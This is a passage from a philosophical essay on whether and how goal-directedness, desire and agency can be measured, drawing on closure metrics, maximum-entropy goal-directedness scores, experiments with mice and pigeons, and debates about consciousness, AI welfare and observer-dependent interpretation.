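where *W* is an interpreter's importance to the system's survival. "Internal" is 1 if the system itself produces or maintains the interpreter, and "functional" is 1 if disturbing it disrupts the link between sensing and acting. Otherwise they are 0. Suppose that a cell has three functional interpreters with weights of 5, 4 and 1, and an experimenter supplies the last. The cell scores 9/10, or 0.9. A thermostat scores 0 because a factory made its sensor. If the investigator includes the factory and a repairer in the system, it scores 1. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore prefer to report the evidence for each constraint separately.

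Their other metrics cover different abilities:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Measurement–control complementarity | How much sensing reveals about the next action, and acting about what the system senses next |
| Anticipatory modulation | How much internal states improve predictions, and how much disrupting them harms later action |
| Affordance reconstruction | How often the system acquires a new and useful link between sensing and acting |
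| Syntactic open-endedness | Whether novelty keeps exceeding what a fixed, finite description could generate |
| Viability-corrected skill acquisition | Skill gained, relative to its costs, while the system stays viable |

López-Díaz and Gershenson look for agency in a combination of scores rather than any single one, because an ordinary control system can score highly on the first metric in the table. They have tested only syntactic open-endedness, in separate work, and they call the programme preliminary. For the other metrics, they discuss what the scores should be. For example, they expect artificial vesicles that grow and reproduce to have a low closure index, because the vesicles do not build interpreters. They also discuss slime moulds and xenobots, which are small artificial bodies made of living cells, but give no measured scores for them.

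*Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* (2025) uses data from software projects to look for causal influence that becomes more symmetrical as variation shrinks and a project settles into a stable pattern. It presents this as consistent with closure and does not claim that the projects are alive. But two pendulum clocks on the same beam can also influence each other equally and settle into a rhythm, even though neither maintains the other's parts. A test of closure would also have to remove part of a project, such as its main contributors, and check whether the project replaced that part.

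### Why behaviour might be enough

Levin and Resnik reject the requirement that a system with goals have a special history or organisation. They hold that a system has a goal if tools for studying goals, such as control theory and behavioural science, help to predict and control it. By this test a thermostat has a goal, and a robot or a computer program could have one too. They do not claim that a thermostat thinks about its goal. In their view, a system can also have a goal without reaching it, so a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if the pregnancy miscarries.

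Levin and Resnik's best argument is that a doctor who treated the double as she would the original would succeed and fail in the same cases, so denying that its heart has a function would not improve her treatment. They accept that history can explain how a system came to pursue a goal, but they think the information stored in its cells and the machinery that acts on that information explain what the system does now.

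But being able to predict and control systems does not explain why some of them last. Bourrat and Barron compare an organism, which can maintain itself and reproduce, with a soup of the same molecules, which cannot. A bacterium and its robot copy differ in a similar way, because the robot needs an experimenter to recharge it. An investigator who knew only that the two swim alike would not expect the robot to stop when the recharging ended.

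Levin and Resnik could respond by observing systems for longer and damaging them in more ways, because self-repair is also behaviour. The bacterium would replace damaged proteins and the robot would not, so behavioural tests can detect much of what organisational accounts require. The person and the double, however, would respond alike to every injury, drug and change of diet, so only evidence about the past could show an investigator which of them had the ancestry that Millikan's account requires.

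## From goal-directed behaviour to desire, consciousness and moral status

Babies seem to attribute goals before they attribute minds. Experimenters showed one-year-olds a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the barrier was gone, the babies looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across, which suggests that they expected the shorter route. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The Teleological Origins of Mentalistic Action Explanations*, argue that babies first explain actions purely teleologically, and that explanations by beliefs and desires develop from this. A teleological explanation requires a goal, the obstacles and an assumption of efficiency, but no view about what the circle thinks or wants.

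Persistence and MEG also compare behaviour with a goal in given surroundings, so a high score supports the kind of explanation that babies use. An investigator needs further premises to conclude that the system wants the goal, feels anything or matters morally.

### Desires as causes

Most philosophers of action start from Donald Davidson's 1963 theory. It holds that a person acts for a reason when a desire, together with a belief that the act will help satisfy it, causes the act. Suppose a woman goes to the kitchen as the phone starts to ring. She wants bread and believes there is some in the kitchen, but she also wants to avoid the call. Either motive would make sense of her walk. On Davidson's theory, her reason is the motive that caused her to go, and a record of her path doesn't show which one that was.

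Davidson later showed that the right cause is not enough to make an act intentional. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement, and it gets him what he wanted, but he does not let go on purpose. The desire has to cause the act in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying exactly what the right way is.

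The theory also requires beliefs and desires to be separate states. Behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, as Bennett (1991) notes in *How to Read Minds in Behavior*, and it shows what the animal thinks only if we know what it wants. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may dislike cheese, or it may want the cheese and be wrong about where it is. Theories like Friston's rely on the single principle of reducing surprise. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain*, warn that this may leave important parts of behaviour unexplained. Belief-like states represent what is probable, and desire-like states represent what is valuable. For example, a person can be certain it will rain while hoping for sun.

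### What an animal has to show

Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, because a believer has to understand that it might be mistaken. Animal psychologists have looked for a test that does not require speech. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate their 1990 requirement that experiments show that an act results from rationally combining a belief that the act causes an outcome with a desire for that outcome. When an animal presses a lever for food, experimenters can test for the belief by breaking the link between the lever and the food, and for the desire by devaluing the food.

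Moving towards food does not meet this requirement. Wayne Hershberger built an apparatus in which a food bowl moved away from chicks that approached it and towards chicks that backed away. The chicks kept approaching, and reached the food only about 30 per cent of the time. If each trial counts as one choice between approaching and backing away, a chick's MEG for getting food is 0.08 nats, but the model that best fits its behaviour is of an animal avoiding food.

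Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that success on 30 per cent of trials might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. In reply, Heyes and Dickinson described a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. When pecking began to cancel the food, the bird gradually stopped. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the bird had been acting on a belief about pecking, getting food when it held back should have encouraged it to keep holding back, but the food set off the pecking again.

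Failing a test is weaker evidence, because an animal may not yet know what an outcome is worth to it, like the rats that had to taste the sucrose again. *Animal Emotion* describes a 1992 study in which Bernard Balleine similarly found that hunger changed how much rats pressed for an unfamiliar food only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. Heyes and Dickinson accept that such results can mislead an experimenter. They still insist that some possible result must count against desire, since otherwise a sunflower turning towards the light could be said to desire it.

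They also don't accept good adaptation as evidence of desire, because natural selection can fit an unthinking response to an animal's usual surroundings. Only unusual surroundings, such as a bowl that moves away as the animal approaches, will show that the response is unthinking.

### Neurons that track progress

If desires and beliefs are internal causes, an investigator can look for them in the brain. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A Cellular Basis for Mapping Behavioural Structure*, trained 13 mice to collect water from four places in a three-by-three maze in a fixed order, then start again at the first. Each new task kept this loop but used a new set of four places. On the first round of a new task, experienced mice went straight from the fourth place back to the first more often than chance would predict, although they had never made that trip for water in that task.

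El-Gaby and colleagues then recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven mice. They found that 74 per cent responded to the fraction of the trip to the next drink that the mouse had completed. A neuron tuned to the halfway point would fire after one square of a two-square trip and after two squares of a four-square trip. The pattern held across different routes and drinking places, and speed, elapsed time and distance did not explain it.

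The activity of some of the neurons also depended on an earlier event. One fired about three-quarters of a loop after the mouse had drunk at a particular place, regardless of where the mouse was by then. Activity in such neurons predicted whether the mouse would return to that place, often tens of seconds later, even after the researchers controlled for its choices in the previous ten rounds.

This is evidence of an internal state that represents the goal, which Okasha thought a goal-directed process might need. But a system can track its progress towards a goal without wanting to reach it, as a car's navigation system does when it calculates how much of a journey remains. An experimenter could test whether the neurons are connected with desire by letting a mouse drink its fill and checking whether the neurons still track its progress. Disrupting the neurons would show whether they help to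 guide the mouse, which recording alone cannot establish.

### Desire as successful interpretation

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Dennett's intentional stance is the best-known version. On this view, desires do not have to be separate internal causes, and MEG is direct evidence of desire because part of having a desire is behaving in a way that the desire explains. Lederman and Mahowald stress that the view allows very simple creatures to have desires and does not presuppose consciousness or intelligence.

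However, behaviour on a single task is not enough to support the interpretation that a system has beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and the ability to plan and act. The initial description of one such agent, in a simulated town, included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent spent the day in a long series of conversations, and the party gradually took shape. Little besides the goal unifies those conversations. An investigator would still have to check that the agent's dispositions as a whole, and not only its party planning, are those of something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

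For language models without this extra machinery, the case is less clear. Lederman and Mahowald note that a model can coin a name for something new, which a photocopier cannot do. An intention to refer to the thing would explain this, and interpretationists may say that the model has one. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of internal representation, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have stable dispositions to act.

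In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita presses the common complaint that interpretationism credits artificial systems with too many mental states. Chalmers avoids this dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by speaking of "quasi-desires", which meet the interpretationist's criteria whether or not they are real desires. He attributes them to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. If he is right, two conversations with the same model may involve two quasi-agents with different aims, and a score based on the pooled transcripts would not describe either of them.

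Other theories require a particular mechanism. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* describes the reward theory of Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, which holds that basic desires are states of a system that learns from rewards. On this theory, a dancer wants his partner to smile if seeing her smile tends to release a signal that reinforces whatever he has just done. A model that no longer learns from rewards might have no desires of this kind, even if a goal predicts its behaviour well.

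Asking a model what it prefers is a poor substitute for either test. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* points out that people show what they value by working for it, which a model can't do when it only chooses between two described outcomes. An experimenter could give a model equally hard problems and see whether it does better when success would bring about the outcome it says it prefers.

### Does pursuing a goal require consciousness?

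A measurement can support the claim that a system pursues goals, but concluding that the system is conscious also requires the premise that whatever pursues goals is conscious. The thermostat is a counterexample to that premise, if it pursues a goal at all. Levin and Resnik say that it does, and that an agent need not be conscious or even alive. They reserve the word "purpose" for agents that can think about having goals.

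Requiring a higher score would not exclude the thermostat. If it selects on or off once a minute, it makes 1,440 choices a day. If the set temperature predicts all of them, its MEG for the day is 998 nats, compared with 6.9 for the mouse's ten perfect choices. The counterexample assumes that thermostats feel nothing, which few people doubt. But in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers took seriously the idea that a thermostat might have some very simple experience, and a goal-directedness score could not rule this out.

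Another response is to replace the first premise with one about life. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that an organism has a concern for its own existence because it has to keep renewing itself to exist. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness may depend on the way living bodies regulate themselves. A premise of this kind excludes the thermostat, and López-Díaz and Gershenson's procedure for detecting closure would be more relevant than MEG. But bacteria maintain themselves too, so anyone who accepts such a premise has to either accept that bacteria feel or treat self-maintenance as only necessary for feeling and say what else is required.

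*Consciousness*, a paper from November 2025, builds on a theory by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who treat an open-ended ability to learn new combinations of stimuli and actions as a sign of consciousness. The paper suggests that animals with this ability find exploring pleasant in itself because it leads to useful knowledge. An experimenter can establish that an animal learns in this way and that it explores when no food is on offer, but these findings alone don't establish that exploring feels pleasant.

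Balleine's experiments with hungry rats suggest a more specific connection. He and Dickinson proposed that an animal's goal-directed system learns what a food is worth from changes in how much the animal likes it. If so, feeling may help animals pursue goals, and rats may have to taste a food again because they learn its value through pleasure. However, according to *"Liking" as an Early and Editable Draft of Long-Run Affective Value*, liking changes much less than wanting does, so it probably does not provide all the information about a food's value. Researchers also judge a rat's liking from behaviour such as licking its lips, which is only indirect evidence of pleasure.

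Evidence about what people feel is better, because they can report it. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man who had lost his visual cortex to strokes on both sides of his brain. He walked down a corridor strewn with boxes and chairs without hitting any, and was not aware of having avoided anything. So a person can steer round an obstacle without being aware of seeing it. But the man was conscious and had agreed to walk down the corridor, so his case does not show that a creature with no consciousness at all could have aims.

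Self-reports from language models are harder to trust. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that these models capture common patterns in how people use language, but not their sentience. A model that writes "I want to continue" may be reproducing such a pattern.

### Can agency matter morally without feeling?

A being has moral status if others ought to take account of it for its own sake. The argument from goal-directedness to moral status has four steps:

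1. The system behaves as if it is pursuing goals.
2. It has desires.
3. A being with desires fares well when they are satisfied and badly when they are frustrated.
4. A being that can fare well or badly has moral status.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that many theories of mind support the second step for language agents, and that leading theories of wellbeing support the third. They do not claim to have proved that any AI system has wellbeing. A measurement can support the first step and, if interpretationism is true, the second. The third and fourth steps are claims about value, which no record of behaviour or brain activity could establish.

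Peter Singer would reject the third step for a being that feels nothing. In *Animal Liberation* (1975) he argued that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things, so kicking a stone along the road does not wrong it. On this view, nobody is worse off if an agent that feels nothing fails to hold its party, and a high score matters morally only if the argument from goal-directedness to consciousness also succeeds.

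Chalmers tests the view that moral status depends on being able to suffer by imagining beings, named after the Vulcans of *Star Trek*, who are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. If it would be monstrous to kill one for convenience, the view is wrong. The example does not show whether moral status depends on consciousness, since the Vulcans are conscious.

Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals* (2019) that a being with preferences and plans could count morally even if it felt nothing. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), treat it as a realistic possibility that "robust agency" is enough for moral status. At a minimum, a system with robust agency would act on states that function as beliefs, desires and intentions, which requires more than persistence. In more demanding forms, it would also reflect on those states and judge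 whether it has good reason for them.

Naidoo (2023), in *What Does It Mean to Be an Agent?*, proposes using information-based measures to rank AI systems by agency, so that regulators need not first decide whether the systems are conscious. The proposal draws on the Kantian idea that a person has a purpose of their own. Such a ranking might help a regulator decide where a system is suitable for use, but it would not settle whether a high rank gives the system any rights.

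Scores for goal-directedness also don't measure the reflection that more demanding forms of agency require. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two addicts, one who hates his craving and one who is content with it. If both seek the drug equally hard, they have the same persistence and the same MEG. An experimenter could tell them apart by offering a treatment that removes the craving, which the unwilling addict would accept and the willing one would refuse. Similarly, an AI agent's response to an offer to replace one of its goals would be evidence about whether it endorses that goal. Singer and Kagan could agree on the result and still disagree about whether replacing the goal against the agent's choice would wrong it.

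## Does the number describe the system or the observer's model?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can give a result that different observers agree on, because a score depends on how the observer models the system as well as on the system. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, nobody can measure purpose objectively, and observers lack the shared result they need to argue about what it means.

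### A goal for every system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved that every system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal. They describe a system by its policy, which here means a full account of how it would act after any sequence of inputs, so an observer who knows the policy has nothing more to learn by watching the system.

They pair this policy with a "teleo-environment", an imagined world that receives the system's actions and sends back inputs, along with a success signal that the system cannot see. The policy is optimal for that world if no other policy is more likely to succeed at least once. An observer can then consistently treat the system as believing that it lives in that world and trying to succeed there. As in Biehl and Virgo's test, the result does not depend on the system's real surroundings.

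An observer can interpret any system as optimal by imagining a "doom environment", where every policy has the same zero chance of success and so none is better than another. This interpretation is useless for prediction because it fits whatever the system does.

A useful reading would make one policy better than all the others. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor and colleagues prove that such a reading exists for all deterministic systems, which always do the same thing after the same inputs, and only for those systems. The proof builds a world around the policy. If the policy is a mouse always turning right, success in that world has a three in four chance at each step, but becomes impossible once the mouse has turned left. A mouse that always turns right is certain to succeed eventually. A mouse that turns left on its third move gets only three chances, so it fails with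 probability (1/4)³, or 1/64. The same construction works for any fixed rule, even a pointless one.

It fails for a mouse that tosses a coin to decide its first turn. This mouse is a mixture of one that starts by going left and one that starts by going right. Its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well.

Systems with limited abilities are an exception. Suppose a driver needs the second exit on a motorway, but all the exits look alike and she can't remember how many she has passed. If she drives past each exit with probability *p*, she leaves at the second with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the single best policy for a driver without memory, although a driver with a memory could do better.

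Requiring a reading to hold up over time does not rule out trivial readings. McGregor and colleagues show that an optimal policy stays optimal as the system acts and receives inputs, if the observer updates the imagined world by Bayes' rule and assumes that success has not happened yet. That assumption makes sense when one success is enough. For example, someone who has to get a single message through should act as if her earlier attempts failed, because if one of them succeeded, nothing she does now matters.

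McGregor and colleagues describe their result as a kind of "no-go theorem" that challenges attempts, such as that of Orseau and colleagues, to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour. But the theorem concerns only whether a description fits, while Orseau and colleagues ask which description predicts better, given how plausible each was beforehand. To construct the world for the right-turning mouse, an observer must already know everything the mouse will do, so the reading adds no predictive power, just as with Dennett's lectern. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework cannot rank readings, and they doubt that this kind of reading would often help to explain a real agent. The theorem shows that having some goal that fits does not make a system special, but a system could still be special because a goal predicts its behaviour unusually well.

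### Ten steps and three scores

A trivial goal can also earn a perfect score. Suppose that someone tosses a coin to write a list of ten steps, each left or right, and trains a mouse to follow the list along a corridor. The list happens to contain five of each, so the mouse ends where it began. Before each step, an experimenter tosses another coin and drops a crumb of cheese just to the left or right of the mouse. The mouse's MEG depends on the target:

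| Target | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| The ten steps themselves | 6.93 |
| The mouse's final position | 1.40 |
| The number of crumbs it eats | 0 |

If utility can depend on the steps, an observer can award a point for each step that matches the list. The mouse then follows the only optimal policy and gets the maximum score for ten two-way choices, 10 ln 2. If utility depends only on the final position, the observer's best choice is to reward ending at the start. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 252 end there, so knowing this goal raises the predicted probability of the mouse's sequence from 1/1,024 to 1/252, and the score is ln(1,024/252). The mouse eats half the crumbs on average, as it would by moving at random, so its score for crumbs is zero.

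MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the observer allows flexible enough utility functions. They therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. To avoid the problem, they choose a target that excludes the actions.

Without that restriction, MEG measures only how far a system's choices are from random. The lopsided mouse described earlier, which makes mistakes only when the cheese is on its right, scores 0.19 when the goal is cheese. If utility can also depend on which way the mouse turns and where the cheese is, the score rises to 0.36, because the goal can now include the lopsidedness. A mouse that always turns right because of a stiff leg would get the maximum score, 0.69. This matches McGregor and colleagues' theorem that a goal can single out any deterministic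 behaviour.

The score also depends on which options the observer records. A mouse that always runs due east scores 0.69 if the observer records only east or west. If the observer records 360 headings and the target is the exact heading, the mouse scores ln 360, or 5.89. If the observer still records 360 headings but the target is the half of the arena the mouse reaches, with 180 headings leading to each half, the score is 0.69 again. Recording more options raises the maximum possible score, but it raises the mouse's score only when the target also distinguishes between the added options.

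MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend treating MEG as a measure of how much evidence a particular set of variables provides for goal-directedness. On this reading, the zero for crumbs is not evidence that the mouse has no goals, because the observer may have failed to measure the goal it is pursuing.

### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel and colleagues argue that even a yes-or-no verdict about agency depends on the observer's choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a 2009 account by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its actions to those goals. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer must make a choice before checking for any of these four properties.

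If a program uses a neural network to process what it observes, the boundary between the system and its environment could enclose the whole network and the random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Nan Jiang showed in 2019 that even the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary lies.

The source of an action is sometimes easy to identify. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it gets its energy from the ball. But to apply the idea to a causal diagram, someone has to choose the variables. The test by Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse and none in another.

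The observer needs a rule to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. Abel and colleagues mention several candidates, including a preference for simple goals and Dennett's criterion of usefulness.

The observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule for switching the heater never does, so it adapts only if a change in output is enough without a change in the rule. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

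The thermostat example also shows the limits of the argument. Two observers who disagree about whether a thermostat adapts may agree on every fact about how it works, and their disagreement ends once each explains what they mean by "adapts". Similarly, a thermostat alone and a thermostat with its heater are different systems, so different verdicts about them would not conflict. Abel and colleagues anticipate this point about boundaries and reply that the other three properties would still depend on a frame.

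Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying there are several options. But an engineer who wants to know why a room is cold has a good reason to treat the thermostat and heater as one system. Abel and colleagues give no formal proof of their thesis and leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, so they have not ruled out that some frames are better than others.

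### How fine is a goal?

Even with the frame fixed, an observer must decide how precisely to describe the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard treat a goal as a list of conditions, and an observer can always add another. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within an hour. If she wins every match easily and quickly, her record fits all three goals. Similarly, the mouse's behaviour may fit both wanting any cheese and wanting only this piece. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether someone whose goal is to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to it.

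The system's own view of its goal may not help an observer choose between descriptions of that goal. For example, an astronaut may think she is flying to the Evening Star, while an astronomer tells her that she is on her way to Venus. Both descriptions name the same place, and her behaviour on the journey may not favour either one.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only the relation between a system and the framework an observer uses to model it. They add that if Dennett is right, several interpretations can be equally valid as long as each predicts successfully, which they think rules out objective measurement. But Dennett held that how well each interpretation predicts is an objective fact. If "food" and "cheese" predict a mouse's behaviour equally well in a maze where cheese is the only food, both get the same MEG, which is correct because nothing in the maze distinguishes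 them.

The mouse's goal may also be vague in itself. If the mouse runs as eagerly to mozzarella as to cheddar, "cheddar" is too narrow a description of its goal. If mozzarella is new to the mouse and it reacts differently each time, there may be no fact yet about whether its goal includes mozzarella, and a careful observer would leave the question open.

### Relative, like velocity

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference without being subjective. A passenger walking forward in a train that moves at 30 metres per second may have a velocity of 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone who uses the same frame will get the same figure. A defender of measurement can say the same of the mouse in the corridor, which scores 6.93 relative to its steps and 0 relative to crumbs.

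The number then describes a relation between the mouse and a target. The observer chooses the target, but once it is fixed, only a change in the mouse or its surroundings can change the score. If observers agree on the list of options, a mouse that chooses among them with equal probability scores zero for every target. A positive score for any target therefore shows that the mouse does not choose this way, provided the observer knows its policy and is not relying on a few lucky runs.

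The comparison with velocity is imperfect. A physicist who knows one of the passenger's velocities and the speed of the train can calculate the other velocity, but an observer can't calculate the mouse's score for crumbs from its score for steps without going back to the mouse's policy. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about intermediate goals gives only a partial conversion, an inequality between some pairs of scores.

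The other weakness is that the comparison gives no reason to prefer one target over another. A physicist can accept the carriage and the track as equally good frames of reference. But most people would say that a mouse seeking crumbs has a goal, while one following an arbitrary list has only a routine. If all targets are equally good, the mouse following the list is as purposeful as a mouse can be.

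### Charging for complicated goals

One way to rank targets is to penalise goals that take longer to describe. Suppose the observer subtracts ln 2 nats from the score for every bit in the description. An arbitrary list of ten left or right steps takes ten bits, so the penalty is 6.93 nats and the list-follower's score for its own steps falls to zero. Now suppose the goal of eating crumbs takes 20 bits to describe, and another mouse goes to the crumb every time. After 100 steps, this mouse scores 69.3 nats before the penalty and 55.4 after subtracting 13.9. The description of its goal stays the same length however many steps it takes, while an arbitrary list grows with every step.

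This deals with the list only in a suitable language. If the language has a one-bit name for that particular list, the penalty is 0.69 nats, leaving the list-follower with 6.24. Programmers would call such a language rigged, but there is no agreed definition of a language that isn't rigged.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a deeper problem. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer who wants to know someone's goals has to infer two things at once: the goals and the "planner", the procedure that turns goals into actions. Many pairs produce exactly the same behaviour:

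| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Nothing matters | Acts this way whatever the goal |
| To do whatever the person in fact does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid whatever the person in fact does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| What the person really wants | The person's real mixture of skill and error |
| The opposite of what the person really wants | The real planner, applied to the reversed goal |

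Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the first three pairs are among the simplest available. Any pair that produces a person's behaviour contains a description of it, so no pair can be much simpler than that description. The first three pairs add almost nothing to it, but the realistic pair adds a good deal because it also specifies which actions are mistakes. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour a trivial pair over the true one.

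The last pair is about as simple as the true one, since it only adds two reversals. For example, a chess player who wants to win and usually plays well could also be described as one who wants to lose and is very bad at losing. Both descriptions give the same move in every position, so watching more games would not show which one is correct.

MEG avoids the trivial planners by fixing in advance how a system turns goals into actions, but it gives a goal and its opposite the same score. The variant that scores avoidance negatively distinguishes the two, on the assumption that a system that reliably gets cheese is not trying to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, because no observation of behaviour could establish it. They point out that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. This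 may explain why human observers agree about the chess player, but their agreement depends partly on what they have in common.

### White cheese and a yellow sponge

Experiments can separate goals that coincide in ordinary conditions. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow. Suppose yellow cheese lies on one side of a junction, with nothing on the other, and the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. Its score is 0.37 nats per choice whether the experimenter takes its goal to be cheese or yellow things. The experimenter then puts white cheese on one side and a yellow sponge on the other, and the mouse goes to the sponge 90 per cent of the time.

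| Trials | MEG per choice for yellow things | MEG per choice for cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow cheese or nothing | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| White cheese or yellow sponge | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.37 | 0 |

In the second row's trials, the mouse avoids cheese as reliably as it seeks yellow things, and MEG counts avoidance as much as pursuit, so both goals get the same score. The difference appears only when the observer uses one utility function and one level of rationality, *β*, for both kinds of trial. Seeking yellow things then predicts all the choices equally well, while seeking cheese predicts half of them well and the other half badly. MacDermott and colleagues hope to draw this distinction between true goals, which keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, and spurious ones, which fit only one set of conditions.

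However, the mouse may want cheese and go to the sponge by mistake because it has learned that yellow things are usually cheese, much as platelets respond to a fatty deposit as if it were a wound. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, an observer always attributes a goal and beliefs about the world together. The experimenter could separate the two by letting the mouse bite the sponge over many trials. The mouse should eventually change sides if it wants cheese, but not if it wants yellow things.

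Further experiments could distinguish yellow things from small yellow things, and so on. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed the theoretical limit of this process in 2016. No experiment can detect changes in the scale or zero point of the utilities, but such changes are harmless. As Armstrong and Mindermann explain, an observer can resolve all other ambiguity by watching a system behave optimally in environments that cover every possible way its actions could have effects.

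According to Arghal and colleagues, this requires a system that sees everything relevant, chooses perfectly and adapts perfectly to each new environment, and an observer who is free to design the environments. They think language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions, and mice would not meet them either. They also cite a proof by Alexis Bellot and colleagues that what an observer can infer about an agent's goals is limited by how far the agent's picture of the world differs from the real one.

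### What another observer would need to know

A study can still report enough for someone else to get the same number. For the mouse and the sponge, the essential details would be these:

| Detail | In this study |
|---|---|
| System boundary | The mouse, without the maze |
| Learning | None between the first trial and the last |
| Options | Left or right, once per trial |
| Target | Whether the mouse reaches something yellow |
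| Utility functions | Any function of that target, with no charge for complexity |
| Model of mistakes | Maximum entropy, with one value of *β* for all trials |
| Situations | Equal numbers of the two kinds of trial, with sides chosen by coin toss |
| Baseline | Each option equally likely |
| Result | 0.37 nats per choice, towards yellow things |

Leaving out any of these could produce a different result. If only one trial in ten used the sponge, for example, the mouse's score for cheese would be 0.22 instead of 0, although the mouse had not changed. A short record with few trials can also inflate the score.

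Researchers should also state how they define success. Arghal and colleagues also ran their two-route test on matching grids without the useless key. The model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, so the key seemed to hurt performance. But 76.0 per cent of its moves were optimal with the key and 74.3 per cent without it, so by that measure the key seemed to help. Both differences are small, and a reader who saw only one could misjudge the key's effect.

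Finally, researchers should list the targets they tried and rejected. An observer who searches all 1,024 lists of ten steps will always find one that the mouse followed perfectly, even if the mouse was wandering at random.
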